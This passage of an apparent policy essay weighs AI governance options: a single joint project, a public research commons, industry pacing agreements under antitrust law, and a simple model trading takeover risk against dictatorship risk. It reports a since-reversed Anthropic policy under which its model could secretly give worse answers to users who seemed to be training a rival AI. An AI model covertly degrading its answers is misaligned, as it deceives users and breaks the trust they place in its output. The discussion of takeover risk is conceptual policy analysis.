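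His earlier worry has some support. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks. A public report of a breakthrough could also prompt China to speed up.

Even so, security justifies hiding the weights and training methods much more than it justifies hiding the existence of a dangerous capability. A project could announce that AI now does most of its research, and publish its argument that the AI is safe, without telling a rival how to copy the system. An announcement might still intensify the race, but without one, outsiders couldn't challenge the project until it was too strong to stop.

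### Between closed laboratories and open weights

In 2026 several researchers objected that the debate offers only two bad options: trusting a few closed laboratories or publishing powerful models for anyone to use. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez accept that nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public. They also think regulation will fail if nearly everyone who understands the technology works for AI companies, because officials would then have to take advice from the people they regulate.

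Asawa and Gonzalez propose a new kind of public-interest institution that does advanced research itself and advises policymakers. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where the details were secret but enough independent scientists understood the subject to warn the public and challenge the government. AI companies currently decide which outside researchers get access, what they may study and when to cut them off. Asawa and Gonzalez want rules to govern those decisions.

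Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He proposes a "research commons" in which scientists from many institutions would share advanced computers and models. He argues that fields such as aviation became safe because people could openly find and correct mistakes. He also cites an Anthropic policy under which its model could give users worse answers, without telling them, when they seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

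A commons would mainly give challengers better evidence. Its researchers could advise a court or parliament on whether a project's claims were plausible, and they wouldn't need the project's approval to keep their jobs. The commons couldn't enforce anything, though. Konwinski concedes that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, so its researchers might need access to those companies' models to know what the most capable AI can do.

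A commons' independence would depend on its funders. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some leading AI companies started with similar ideals and then needed so much money that they took on commercial investors. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to support the new institutions permanently. But a government could cut funding to a commons that embarrassed it, so it would be wise to have several large funders and money set aside in advance.

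### Agreements to slow down

Companies could also coordinate without merging. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower, more careful AI development. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from democratic governments. He also wanted agreements with authoritarian countries. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

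American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to pause development. Lawfare explains that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Courts normally treat such agreements as illegal whatever their purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing law, such as a statute covering joint research, offers only partial protection.

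*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, the three companies were already discussing an industry standards body.

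Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the companies are writing safety rules that call for staff and procedures they already have but smaller competitors would have to pay for. On the other side, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust cases may deter cooperation that would clearly benefit the public, such as joint safety tests. OpenAI also says it put off selling shares to the public this year because of its safety work, which, if true, means it accepted a real cost.

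Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends partly on how it limits progress. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on a capability scale, a competitor's score 90, and both normally gain 20 points a year. If everyone is limited to 10 points a year, the competitor stays 10 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If the limit applies only to models above the dangerous level, set at 100, the competitor reaches 100 in six months, when the leader is at 105, so the gap halves to 5 points. The second rule protects the leader less, but it brings another company to the dangerous level sooner.

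Antitrust law already gives outsiders a way to challenge these agreements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the suit relies on rights that are rare in AI. Customers can have standing to sue in court, and if they win, they can usually recover three times their damages. A broad antitrust waiver would remove these rights just as the companies begin making joint decisions that affect everyone.

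A narrow waiver could replace some of them. It could apply only to published agreements, expire after a year, and let smaller developers and customers object to a regulator with the power to cancel it. The US Department of Justice already has a procedure in which companies describe a planned agreement and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department publishes its answer, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether pacing needed special protection or only ordinary antitrust law.

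People who want the slowdown would be unable to make the companies keep a voluntary promise. In June, before the pacing debate, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

### What the disagreement turns on

Analysts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how much a single project would help. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is m with several projects, and a single project would reduce it by a fraction c. Suppose also that centralising would raise the chance of a permanent human dictatorship by d. If the two outcomes are equally bad, centralising is better when

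cm > d

With m at 8% and c at a quarter, the benefit is 2 percentage points, so a modest increase in the danger of dictatorship would outweigh it. With m at 60% and the same c, the benefit is 15 points. Hadshar and Davidson estimate a low m and also expect c to be small, because China would respond. Scher and colleagues are far more worried about a takeover but don't support a joint project either. They prefer a halt because they think a joint project would fail to make superintelligence safe, which amounts to a small c.

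The speed of progress matters too. If AI improves gradually, governments, courts and rival companies will have time to notice abuses and still be strong enough to act. A sudden leap could leave the first project free to ignore them. The person who made the Intelsat proposal has become less confident in it, partly because he now thinks a smaller leap is more likely and partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

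The answer also depends heavily on the government in charge. A single project needs a government that can run it well and is willing to be overruled, while several projects need one that can regulate them. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the same government would be responsible in either case, so a country that could be trusted with a single project might not need to centralize.
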